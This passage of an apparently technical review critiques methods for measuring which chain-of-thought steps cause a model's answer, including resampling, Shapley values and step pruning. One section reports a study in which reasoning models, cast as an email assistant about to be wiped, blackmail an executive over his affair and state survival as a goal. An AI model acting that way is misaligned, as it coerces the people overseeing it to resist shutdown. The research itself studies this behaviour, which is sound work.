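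This matters for deletion tests that keep the later text, because a step can prompt checks in that text that preserve the answer even after the step is deleted.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for requiring a lot of compute and for yielding no attributions from one unit of text to another, but the formula above is such an attribution. The paper's criticism that the measure is less local is stronger, since a full rollout mixes a sentence's direct effect with everything that follows from it.

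### Removing an idea every time it comes back

Macar and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, extend the filter to the rest of the trace. Their *resilience* measure works as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is most similar to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the content has returned. Add one to the count, cut the text just before the matching sentence and resample from there.
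4. Stop when no sentence passes the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

In the theatre trace, the model might first replace step 3 with "The theatre has 14 × 12 = 168 seats." This matches the target, so the count goes to one and the model tries again. Next it might write that 38 seats are broken before multiplying. The count goes to two, and the new cut comes after the remark about broken seats, which stays in the text. On the third attempt it might write "14 × 12 − 38 = 130" and finish. If the embedding model places this far enough from the target, the procedure ends with a resilience of two. The final answer is still right because the model worked out the product without writing it down. Repeated resampling removes written regeneration but does not prevent this silent recovery.

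*Counterfactual++ importance* then uses only rollouts from which the content has gone:

counterfactual++ importance = D[p(A′ᵢ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(Aᵢ)]

Macar and colleagues describe this as the effect of a sentence when its content is absent from the entire trace. But the condition covers only sentences from position i onwards. If a researcher tests the check in step 6 of the theatre trace, the 168 remains in steps 3 and 4, so the score will be close to zero even if the procedure keeps the number out of the later text. To measure the content's effect, the researcher has to start resampling at the first sentence that contains it.

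### Planning and self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues tried the measure on a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment". The prompt casts the model as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Company emails reveal that the new chief technology officer, Kyle, will wipe Alex in seven minutes, that nobody else can stop him in time, and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair.

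Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

With ordinary counterfactual importance, all sentence types scored about the same, so the measure couldn't show which type drove the decision. With counterfactual++ importance, planning sentences stood out, such as one where the model decides to email Kyle about exposing the affair. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements look more like rationalisations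 than causes of the blackmail, though they call this a null finding and don't claim it is definitive.

The labelling instructions put a plan under self-preservation if it stresses survival, so that group probably includes some real plans. These should have raised the group's score, which makes its low score more convincing. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

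The conclusion is also weaker because a model may mention its survival several times, and the procedure leaves every mention before the tested sentence in place. The prompt also tells Alex to consider what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. If the model picks up the motive from the prompt and from earlier sentences, removing one more statement of it will change nothing. The result is therefore good evidence that no single one of these sentences is needed, but much weaker evidence about whether the motive affects the model's behavior.

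The scores are also oddly small. Chance alone should produce a divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts with two possible outcomes, and more with six, yet the reported values are well below that. Either the outcome was already nearly certain at most of these sentences, or the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts. If it was nearly certain, hardly any sentence at those positions could have scored highly, whatever its content.

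Noise could also raise planning's score relative to self-preservation's. KL divergence cannot be negative, so random error pushes it upwards, especially with fewer rollouts. With ten rollouts on one side and 100 on the other, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.055 for two outcomes. Content that keeps reappearing after removal may leave fewer usable rollouts, which would inflate its score. A shuffled baseline, which randomly divides rollouts from a single position into groups of the same sizes, would show how much of the gap between planning and self-preservation is due to noise.

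### Sentences the model would have written itself

Macar and colleagues also tested whether the origin of an inserted sentence matters. To discourage blackmail and, in a related scenario, whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that raised a doubt, an ethical concern, a possible consequence or an alternative, or that told the model to pause or question its approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's trace, or taken from the same model's trace in a different run. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

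The off-policy insertions had almost no effect on the final decision. The on-policy insertions had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at the five most influential positions and at random ones. In their conference slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that foreign text triggers error correction, as if the model treated the sentence as "not me" or "not relevant".

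The immediate reactions only partly fit this explanation. A language model compared the text just before and just after each insertion and judged whether the model under study had ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table leaves out the acknowledgements.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changes | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changes |
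|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. But they changed their immediate plan after more than 60% of the off-policy insertions, nearly as often as after on-policy ones, so most off-policy sentences had an initial effect. That effect seems to have faded later, or the new plan led to another way of making the same threat.

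The two kinds of sentence also differ in content. Typical off-policy insertions were "But I'm not sure" and "Let me consider a different approach." One on-policy sentence was "However, that's speculative", directly after the model had speculated that someone else might have Kyle's passcode. It is an objection to a particular idea, and might have worked just as well if a person had written it. Macar and colleagues did have an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, but these were still less effective than resampled ones. They conclude that a sentence has to fit what the model tends to write and that high token probabilities are not enough.

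The results differed in mathematics, where the model ignored only 9% of handwritten sentences but 32% of resampled ones. On a separate scale from 0 to 5 for the strength of the immediate effect, resampled sentences scored slightly higher, at 3.84 against 3.49. The two measures conflict, and neither shows the clear advantage for resampled sentences seen in the blackmail scenario. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Most studies that insert errors use mathematics, so the oddness of the inserted text may be a smaller problem for them than the blackmail results suggest. However, the insertions here were doubts and questions rather than wrong numbers.

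Models don't generally ignore off-policy text, either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that joins the prompt from one decision to the opening of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, a forced choice matched the transplanted reasoning with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the prompt's original action with a probability of only 0.13 to 0.17. A long stretch of foreign reasoning is harder to dismiss than one sentence, and a forced choice leaves no room for written correction, whereas Macar and colleagues' models could correct themselves as they kept writing.

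### What the filter lets through

Counterfactual++ importance depends on an automated measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original sentence is below 0.8, the median for their sentence pairs. Macar and colleagues also use a median, with a different embedding model. A median threshold labels half of the replacements as different, even if the model nearly always rewrites the same content.

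Embeddings also reflect topic and wording more than truth. An embedding comparison would probably match "14 rows of 12 seats make 158 seats" to the original sentence, which gives 168, despite the wrong number. It might also miss "So that's 168 in total" because the correct result is worded differently.

Long traces cause the opposite error. The resilience procedure searches the whole continuation for the best match, so each additional sentence adds another chance of a false match. If an unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, a continuation of 100 unrelated sentences will contain at least one false match 63% of the time. Early sentences and sentences with stock wording will therefore look more resilient than they are. Human readers could check a sample of the matches to estimate how often this happens.

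Discarding rollouts where the content returns can also bias the estimate through selection. Take the earlier example of a good and a poor approach, where true accuracy without the content is 30%, and suppose the content returns 99% of the time under the good approach and 80% under the poor one. A researcher who discards every rollout where it returns will keep 20 rollouts that use the poor approach for each one that uses the good approach, and will estimate an accuracy of about 3%.

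Resampling from the point of return does better because it keeps the text up to that point, including the choice of approach. The estimate is 6% with up to ten attempts per rollout, 23% with up to 100, and 30% only with no limit. The maximum number of rounds in the published algorithm therefore affects the result, and a study that uses the measure should report how many rollouts reached the limit.

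After the researcher has rejected the model's preferred sentence twenty times, each sentence in the trace is still on-policy given the ones before it, but the model would almost never produce the trace as a whole. The result shows what happens when something prevents the model from writing the idea down. That is the right comparison for judging whether the written idea is needed, but the estimate comes from text far from the model's normal behaviour.

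### Scoring each step by its advantage

Du and colleagues don't use a filter and score a step by its advantage. They can base the score on either the correct answer or the original trace's answer, and they mostly use the original trace's answer because it concerns what the model actually did.

They have two complaints about KL divergence besides its noise when few replacements differ. It has no sign, so a step that leads the model towards its answer can have the same score as one that leads it away. It also counts shifts between answers that don't matter to the researcher. In the binary-digits problem, suppose half the rollouts give the right answer, 19, both before and after some sentence, while the other half switch from 20 to 18. The chance of the right answer hasn't changed, so the advantage for correctness is zero. But the KL divergence is infinite unless the researcher smooths the counts,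 because one answer has disappeared.

The tradeoff is that the baseline for advantage includes resamples that regenerate the step, so a logically necessary step can score zero. Only the filtered measures are meant to estimate how much such a step matters.

Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per step. Testing hundreds of steps separately would produce many false positives, so they model the probability of the outcome as constant between jumps and look for the jumps. They count a step as consequential if the probability that its jump exceeds 0.1 is at least 95%. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps met this threshold, and the share was even lower with thinking on. A researcher who tests a few steps at random will therefore nearly always get a null result.

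Du and colleagues' results agree only partly with the ranking of plans above calculations. In correct answers from the thinking model, expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most often consequential, as Bogdan and colleagues would expect, but so were calculations. A 1.7-billion-parameter model may get more calculations wrong, which would make a correct one less predictable and so more valuable. Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines, so one step can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out. They also left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which may well contain the most backtracking.

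*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks the chance of success along traces for AIME problems and finds both sharp drops and sharp rises. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, the chance falls during a digression, then recovers when the model notices that the problem is symmetric in x and y and when it finds the root of a cubic equation. Deleting the digression from the finished trace would probably leave the answer unchanged, but the digression's advantage would be clearly negative. Resampling can therefore detect a harmful step that the model later overcame.

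### The cost, and where to spend it

Sampling 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations for a single trace. Bogdan and colleagues' traces ran to about 4,200 tokens, so if the continuations average half that length, they total about 30 million tokens. Repeated removal takes even more. Macar and colleagues call this computational demand the main limitation of resampling and suggest concentrating on the positions that matter most.

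Finding those positions by reading is hard. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps, and the best one, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Training models for the task helped a good deal with incorrect answers, but on correct ones, which ablation studies usually examine, the trained models still reached only 10 to 20% of the possible score.

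*Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses a practical version of the same problem: where in an existing trace it is most worthwhile to let the model continue. Across 41 combinations of models and benchmarks, the value of restarting varied within traces, and checks on fresh rollouts confirmed that concentrating restarts at the more valuable points worked better than spreading them evenly. Fresh rollouts matter because if a researcher estimates the importance of 144 sentences and reports the highest estimate, it will usually be too high, since it ranked first partly by chance. Researchers who single out one pivotal sentence should resample it again before reporting how much it matters.

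Pooling takes less compute if the same kind of sentence recurs in many traces. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé. Reminders that the question was only whether to interview the person raised the acceptance rate for all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" appears with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. The method gives the average effect of a kind of sentence, but cannot measure the effect of a particular sentence in a single trace.

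### When no single sentence carries the effect

Some influences are spread across too many sentences for any measure that scores one sentence at a time to detect. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten points, and for each chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentence of the trace to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

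Moving more of the trace made the model give the hinted answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so part of the influence lay in checks that the model didn't make, which a deletion test can't detect. The chosen traces all ended in the hinted answer, and any trace that supports an answer will make that answer more likely. The experiment lacks a comparison with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer, which would show how much of the rise is specific to the hint.

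Du and colleagues' experiment with hints, in which most hinted traces contained no consequential step, seems to contradict this. But their rollouts kept the hint, so whatever text they removed, the model could reread the hint and write more reasoning in its favour. Macar and colleagues moved the text to a prompt without the hint, where the model could not reread it, and found that the text carried much of the influence by itself. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but the same trace could easily give a null result at every sentence in the first design and a steady climb in the second.

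## Scoring sets of steps instead of single steps

Resampling can keep a sentence's content out of the text that follows, but it leaves in place any copy the model wrote earlier. To test whether two steps can substitute for each other, a researcher has to remove them together and compare the result with removing each one alone. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the trace, so the methods differ mainly in which combinations they test and how they divide credit among the steps.

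### Redundancy and joint necessity

Let v(S) be the model's accuracy when the researcher shows it the question and only the steps in the set S, then forces an immediate answer so that it can't regenerate the missing steps.

Steps 3 and 6 of the theatre trace both give 168 seats. If the model can subtract the 38 broken seats silently but cannot multiply 14 by 12 silently, either step is enough. Now suppose the theatre also has a balcony with 13 rows of 17 seats. One step calculates the 168 seats on the main floor, another calculates the 221 in the balcony, and the model needs both. In a third case, the model can do all the arithmetic silently and needs neither step.

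| | Either step is enough | The model needs both | The model needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy with one step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy with both steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each step | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding the steps one at a time in a random order and recording how much accuracy rises with each. A step's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For step i in a trace of n steps,

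φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out step i. With two steps there are only two orders. If either step is enough, the first one added raises accuracy from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 1/2. If the model needs both, the second one added gets the whole rise, and each again averages 1/2. Shapley values therefore detect the redundant pair, which leave-one-out scoring misses, but they can't distinguish it from a pair that the model needs.

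The *interaction term* can:

I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

In a two-step trace, the interaction between the steps equals the leave-one-out score of one step minus the rise from adding that step to an empty trace. It is −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the jointly necessary pair. Anyone who measures both deletion and addition, as Mueller recommends, can calculate it without further tests.

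None of these scores corrects for silent recovery. Shapley values always add up to the accuracy with all steps minus the accuracy with none, and if the model can answer from the question alone, that difference is zero. They also don't show which steps the original run used. Steps 3 and 6 get half the credit each, even though step 4 took its total from step 3.

### Repeated results get less credit

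Suppose the balcony version also includes the check from step 6. Call the main-floor calculation A, its check A′ and the balcony calculation B. The model needs B and at least one of the other two.

Deleting one step at a time gives B, the balcony total, a score of 1 and gives A and A′, the two copies of the main-floor total, scores of 0. The Shapley values are 2/3 for B and 1/6 each for A and A′, so the main-floor total gets only 1/3 of the credit, although the model needs both totals equally. The imbalance grows with every repetition. If the trace contained nine copies of the main-floor total, they would share a tenth of the credit. A result that a reasoning model keeps checking can therefore get a very low score for each copy.

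Treating all copies as one step restores the split to 1/2 each. But the researcher then has to decide which sentences count as copies, and judging whether sentences have the same meaning is difficult for the same reasons as in resampling.

The interaction between two steps also depends on which other steps are present. For A and A′, it is −1 when B is in the trace and 0 when B is absent, since neither helps without B. Averaged over the third step being present or absent, the interaction is −1/2 for A and A′ and +1/2 for A and B.

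### Shapley values on traces

*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023) uses Shapley values to assign credit to the numbers in a model's reasoning. Gao's example is a model that looks at several places in the text and chooses the most common value. If there are three such places, each gets a third of the credit.

Gao turned to scoring sets of steps after a test with inserted errors. In each of GPT-4's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, Gao replaced one number with another within 3 of it, discarded the text after it and let the model continue. The final answer was still right 68% of the time, and 65% of the time on problems that GPT-4 could not solve in a single pass without written reasoning. The test used only 100 examples per setting, but it suggests that choosing such problems does little to prevent recovery from a single error.

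To calculate Shapley values, Gao blanked out numbers with underscores and measured how this changed the probability of each later number. Some patterns are easy to interpret, such as a 3 that depended heavily on the "23 − 20" before it. Gao also used entropy to measure how widely the credit was spread on one example. The average entropy was 0.80 nats for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, roughly equivalent to 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 equally weighted sources. More capable models may draw on more redundant copies, or they may combine more numbers that are all needed, and Shapley values look the same in both cases. Gao rescaled the credit for each number to add up to 1, so a number that the model could predict almost entirely from the question would still appear to have sources.

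One reader objected that Shapley values average over every order in which steps can be added to a set, while the order of a text matters. Each set can keep its steps in their original order, so the objection concerns only the averaging. If we average only over orders in which earlier steps are added first, step 3 of the theatre trace gets all the credit and step 6 gets none, which matches the original run. But when the model needs two steps together, this rule gives all the credit to the later one.

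Later papers have applied Shapley values to other parts of a model's input and output. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues) scores the mathematical expressions from worked examples in a user's prompt. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores whole solutions during training, and uses the term "mutual masking" for the effect of near-duplicates on leave-one-out scores. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps of written instructions for AI agents. In that study, leave-one-out scores and scores for each instruction on its own both produced many ties, but Shapley values separated the instructions. Removing the instructions with the highest Shapley values clearly lowered success rates. The same logic should apply to a trace, but a model writes later steps in response to earlier ones, whereas the instructions are fixed in advance.

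### Searching for a core of steps

Nikankin and colleagues look for a small set of steps, called a *core*, that is enough by itself. A core must meet two conditions. First, when the model is given only the question and the core, at least four of five forced answers must be correct. Second, the model must be reasonably likely to write the core. They measure this with *perplexity*, which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability. They convert it to a scale where the full trace scores 1 and stating the answer straight after the question scores 0, and the core must score at least 0.8.

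The search first finds the shortest opening of the trace that meets both conditions, which discards most of the later checking. It then tries removing steps from that opening, keeping each removal if both conditions still hold, until no more steps can be removed. The order of removal matters, so Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders. One used gradients, which measure how strongly each step influences the probability of later steps. Another used a ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the trace. The third was random. The results below are for HARP, a set of competition mathematics problems.

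| Model | Mean steps in trace | Opening, share of trace | Core, gradient order | Core, random order | Core, Gemini's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.5 | 64.2% | 23.0% | 26.2% | 31.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 95.7 | 56.1% | 26.4% | 29.7% | 41.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 99.4 | 51.2% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 41.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 109.3 | 55.2% | 28.1% | 32.1% | 40.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 191.4 | 34.1% | 26.3% | 24.1% | 35.3% |

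Core sizes are percentages of the opening. Nikankin and colleagues say the gradient order consistently gives the smallest cores, but the random order gave smaller ones for Olmo-3 on HARP. The random order also gave smaller cores than Gemini's ranking for every model on HARP and MATH-500, so reading a trace is again a poor way to find its important steps.

The cores are much larger than single deletions would suggest. For R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500, the average figures imply a core of about 11 sentences. On the same problem set, Zhai and colleagues found that only 0.5% of that model's steps were individually critical, or about one step in every six traces. They used longer steps and left the final answer in place, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable, but redundancy would produce this kind of gap.

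Nikankin and colleagues also changed one step at a time while leaving the rest of the trace intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with "Let me think..." and dots, had another model paraphrase it, or replaced its internal activations with averages from placing the same step in ten other traces. In the vast majority of cases, these changes had no meaningful effect on the answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps, and therefore argue for removing steps in groups. The cores are better evidence of redundancy than these null results, because changing a step the model never used would also have no effect, but such a step should be easy to remove from a core.

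A step in the core didn't necessarily do more in the original run than the steps outside it. If a trace contains A, a copy of it called A′, and B, the search may keep either A and B or A′ and B, depending on whether it tries to remove A or A′ first. It then labels only the remaining copy as important.

The sample also leaves out some of the most obvious redundancy. Nikankin and colleagues remove every step that is enough by itself to give the right answer, then exclude any trace that no longer gives it. The theatre trace would fail this check because steps 3 and 6 would each count as a shortcut. Only 44% of the HARP traces and 52% of the MATH-500 traces that had passed the earlier checks also passed this one.

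Chance also makes the cores look more reliable than they are. A set of steps with a true accuracy of 60% will give at least four right answers out of five about one time in three. A search that tests dozens of removals will accept some such sets by luck, so some of the final cores would probably score below 80% if they were retested with fresh samples.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

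Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start from definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In words, their two basic quantities are:

- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) of a trace is the chance that supplying it would have made the answer right, given that the answer was wrong without it.
- The *probability of necessity* (PN) of a step is the chance that replacing it and rewriting everything after it would have made the answer wrong, given that the answer was right with the original trace.

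They combine the two in the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. If S is the original trace, S′ is the trace with step t replaced and the rest rewritten, and y is the correct answer, then

PNS = P(A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y)

where A_S is the answer the model gives with trace S. If the original trace always gives the right answer, this simplifies to 1 − P(A_S′ = y), the failure rate after the replacement. In the two-step example, both redundant steps have a PN of 0 and both jointly necessary steps have a PN of 1, just as with leave-one-out scoring. Sufficiency would separate redundant steps from idle ones, but Yu and colleagues measure it only for whole traces.

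Their method is closer to group ablation than the definition suggests. For each step of a correct trace, they remove the step and everything that follows from it. A model writes several replacements, which must differ in meaning from both the removed step and the original continuation. Another model checks whether each new trace is logically sound, and the PNS estimate is the share of new traces that fail this check. The method drops a step if its estimate is below a threshold. Requiring the continuation to differ serves the same purpose as Macar and colleagues' repeated resampling.

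For the two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, a separate model wrote the replacements.

| Model | Problems | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | GSM8K | 23.9 | 3.0 | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| QwQ | MATH-500 | 50.3 | 11.0 | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| QwQ | AIME | 108.7 | 76.7 | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 6.7 | 3.2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
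| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 29.7 | 6.1 | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 157.8 | 68.3 | 79.2% | 92.6% |

Yu and colleagues' method prunes only traces that already give the right answer, and deleting steps from a correct trace can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Something else in the procedure, perhaps the newly written text, must account for the gains in accuracy that they attribute to removing redundant steps. The method also uses the correct answer as an input, so these figures don't show how it would perform on a problem with an unknown answer.

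The separate writer also affects which steps count as necessary. For QwQ's traces, the writer was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. If that model can finish a solution without a step, the method drops the step, even if QwQ needed it.

The method may also drop too many redundant steps. If it drops step 3 because other routes to the answer exist, but then tests step 6 with step 3 still in the trace, it may drop step 6 too, even if the answer needs one of them. Yu and colleagues describe pruning repeatedly until every remaining step is necessary, but their printed pseudocode doesn't update the trace after dropping a step. Testing each step with all previously dropped steps removed from the trace would avoid this.

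### The rigidity scores

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* applies a simpler pair of scores to 16 models. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that give the original answer when shown alone. The paper multiplies necessity by one minus sufficiency, so a model scores 1 if every sentence matters and none is enough by itself. The table shows results for seven of the models on GSM8K and on SST-2, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative.

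| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
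| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Redundant steps would produce low necessity and high sufficiency, but so would steps that the model doesn't need at all. Both kinds of test show the model the review again, so distinguishing these cases requires measuring accuracy with no steps, as with Zhai and colleagues' one-step openings. The paper compares answers with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored one point lower on the reviews with reasoning than without it. For that model and task, this comparison supports the label "decorative" much better than the deletions do.

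The same comparison is less reliable for other models. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 got 0 to 3% of the reviews right, depending on the prompt. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model returned no readable answer. The paper instead concludes that the model can't answer without reasoning.

o4-mini's scores raise the same doubt. With the review and one of its own sentences in view, it gave its original label only 1.6% of the time, again far below chance. An empty reply would count as a changed answer, which would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. Something similar had already happened in this study, when a fault in the answer-reading software gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73% on a news-classification task. After a correction, it was 3.5%. The distilled R1 model's 91% on GSM8K also conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' results,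 where single deletions on the same problems changed the answer at most 4.4% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and its 7-billion-parameter distillation. The paper's main claim, that reinforcement learning produces genuine step-by-step reasoning, rests largely on o4-mini and the distilled R1 models.

For models with hidden reasoning, the deleted sentences come from the visible response, not the reasoning trace. OpenAI doesn't give API users o4-mini's raw chain of thought. The paper prompted each model to think step by step and split the response it received into sentences. For o4-mini, these sentences are an explanation written after the hidden reasoning, and the model can reason privately again when it sees the shortened version. A null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the hidden trace mattered. GPT-5.4's responses averaged 3.8 sentences on GSM8K, which is consistent with their being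 explanations rather than full traces.

The paper's answer to the redundancy objection is also mistaken. Suppose a model has k independent routes to the answer. The paper reasons that deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of these routes, so that

necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

For GPT-5.4 on reviews, with a necessity of 0.1%, this gives a k of at most 1,000. The paper instead takes k to be at least 1,000 and dismisses redundancy because no model could plausibly have so many routes to a positive or negative label. The premise also has a problem, because if each route is sufficient, the answer stays the same as long as one route remains intact. Two routes without a shared step are therefore enough to reduce necessity to zero, so GPT-5.4's score is compatible with just one spare route.

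An experiment in the same paper suggests that redundancy does matter. It used invented reviews with either one clear cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Necessity rose from 8% with one cue to 28% with conflicting cues for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. When a review has only one cue, several sentences of the explanation may restate it, so removing one makes little difference, whereas conflicting cues leave fewer sentences that can make up for the loss.

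The paper's proof that necessity measures causal effects assumes that the model treats the shortened text as a genuine trace. The paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased if the model compensates for the gap. A successful repair would make the estimate too low. As evidence against this bias, the paper cites similar results from shuffling the sentences. But a model that can fill a gap from the question can probably also reorder shuffled sentences or ignore them, so compensation would produce similar results in both tests.

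### The cost of testing sets

A trace of n steps has 2ⁿ subsets. Ten steps give 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 30 give over a billion. Bogdan and colleagues counted an average of 144 sentences per trace, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Researchers can estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders instead. Each order of 144 sentences requires testing 143 intermediate sets. If the sentences share the credit equally, each has a value of about 0.007, and 100 sampled orders give a standard error of about 0.008. Reducing the error to a tenth of the value would take about 14,300 orders, or two million forced answers for a single trace. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of tests by choosing sets that differ by one step from many they have already tested, but this introduces some bias.

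Deleting every pair of sentences takes 10,296 tests and reveals any result that appears exactly twice, but misses one that appears three times because the third copy can still support the answer. Core searches need far fewer tests, at most one per remaining step in each pass. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also keeps the number of forward passes proportional to the number of units in the trace. These methods can't test every combination, so their results depend on the order of removal or on assumptions about how the steps combine.

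Most of these sets are off-policy, and more computing power doesn't change that. Shapley values give equal weight to every size of set, so half the weight falls on traces that have lost at least half their steps. One such version of the theatre trace would read, "Let me check the total another way. The totals agree, so people can use 130 seats." A model's answer to this may depend on how it handles damaged text. Nikankin and colleagues limit the problem with their perplexity condition, but the condition is loose. Thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave similar cores, and the cores grew only at 0.99, because the search had to keep some steps just to make the text more natural.

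Another option is to train a model to write the shorter trace itself. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from 77 steps to 33, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. The same model trained on unpruned traces wrote 55 steps and reached 81.6%, so pruning shortened the reasoning but may have lowered accuracy. The shorter traces are on-policy for the trained model and show that it can solve most of these problems with fewer written steps. But training may have taught it to do more of the reasoning without writing it down, so the steps it no longer writes may still have mattered to the original model.

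## Looking inside the model while it reasons

The methods so far mostly involve changing the text and observing the output. They show what a model does without a step, but not what it did with that step in the original run. Internal measurements can come closer to showing this. A researcher can feed a finished trace back through the model, which repeats essentially the same computation, and record or block parts of that computation without changing the text. In the theatre trace, this might show that step 4 took its 168 from step 3, even though the model still reaches the same answer without step 3.

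### Blocking attention to one sentence

A Transformer draws on earlier text through *attention*. Each layer has several *attention heads*, and each head weights the earlier tokens and draws most of its information from those with the highest weights. Bogdan and colleagues use *attention suppression*, which stops all later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence, in every layer and head. They run the model on the original trace with and without suppression and compute the KL divergence between its two predictions for each later token. They measure the suppressed sentence's direct effect on a later sentence by averaging the logarithm of this divergence over the later sentence's tokens.

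If, as before, the model took the 168 in step 4 from step 3 and cannot multiply 14 by 12 silently, blocking step 3 makes 168 much less likely, because the model must predict the first number in step 4 without access to the total. The researcher then feeds in the 168 anyway, and the 130 that follows is as predictable as before. This test detects the link between steps 3 and 4, which a deletion test that records only the final answer would miss. Blocking each step in turn gives a map of direct links, much like the causal chains that Lewis used to analyze preemption.

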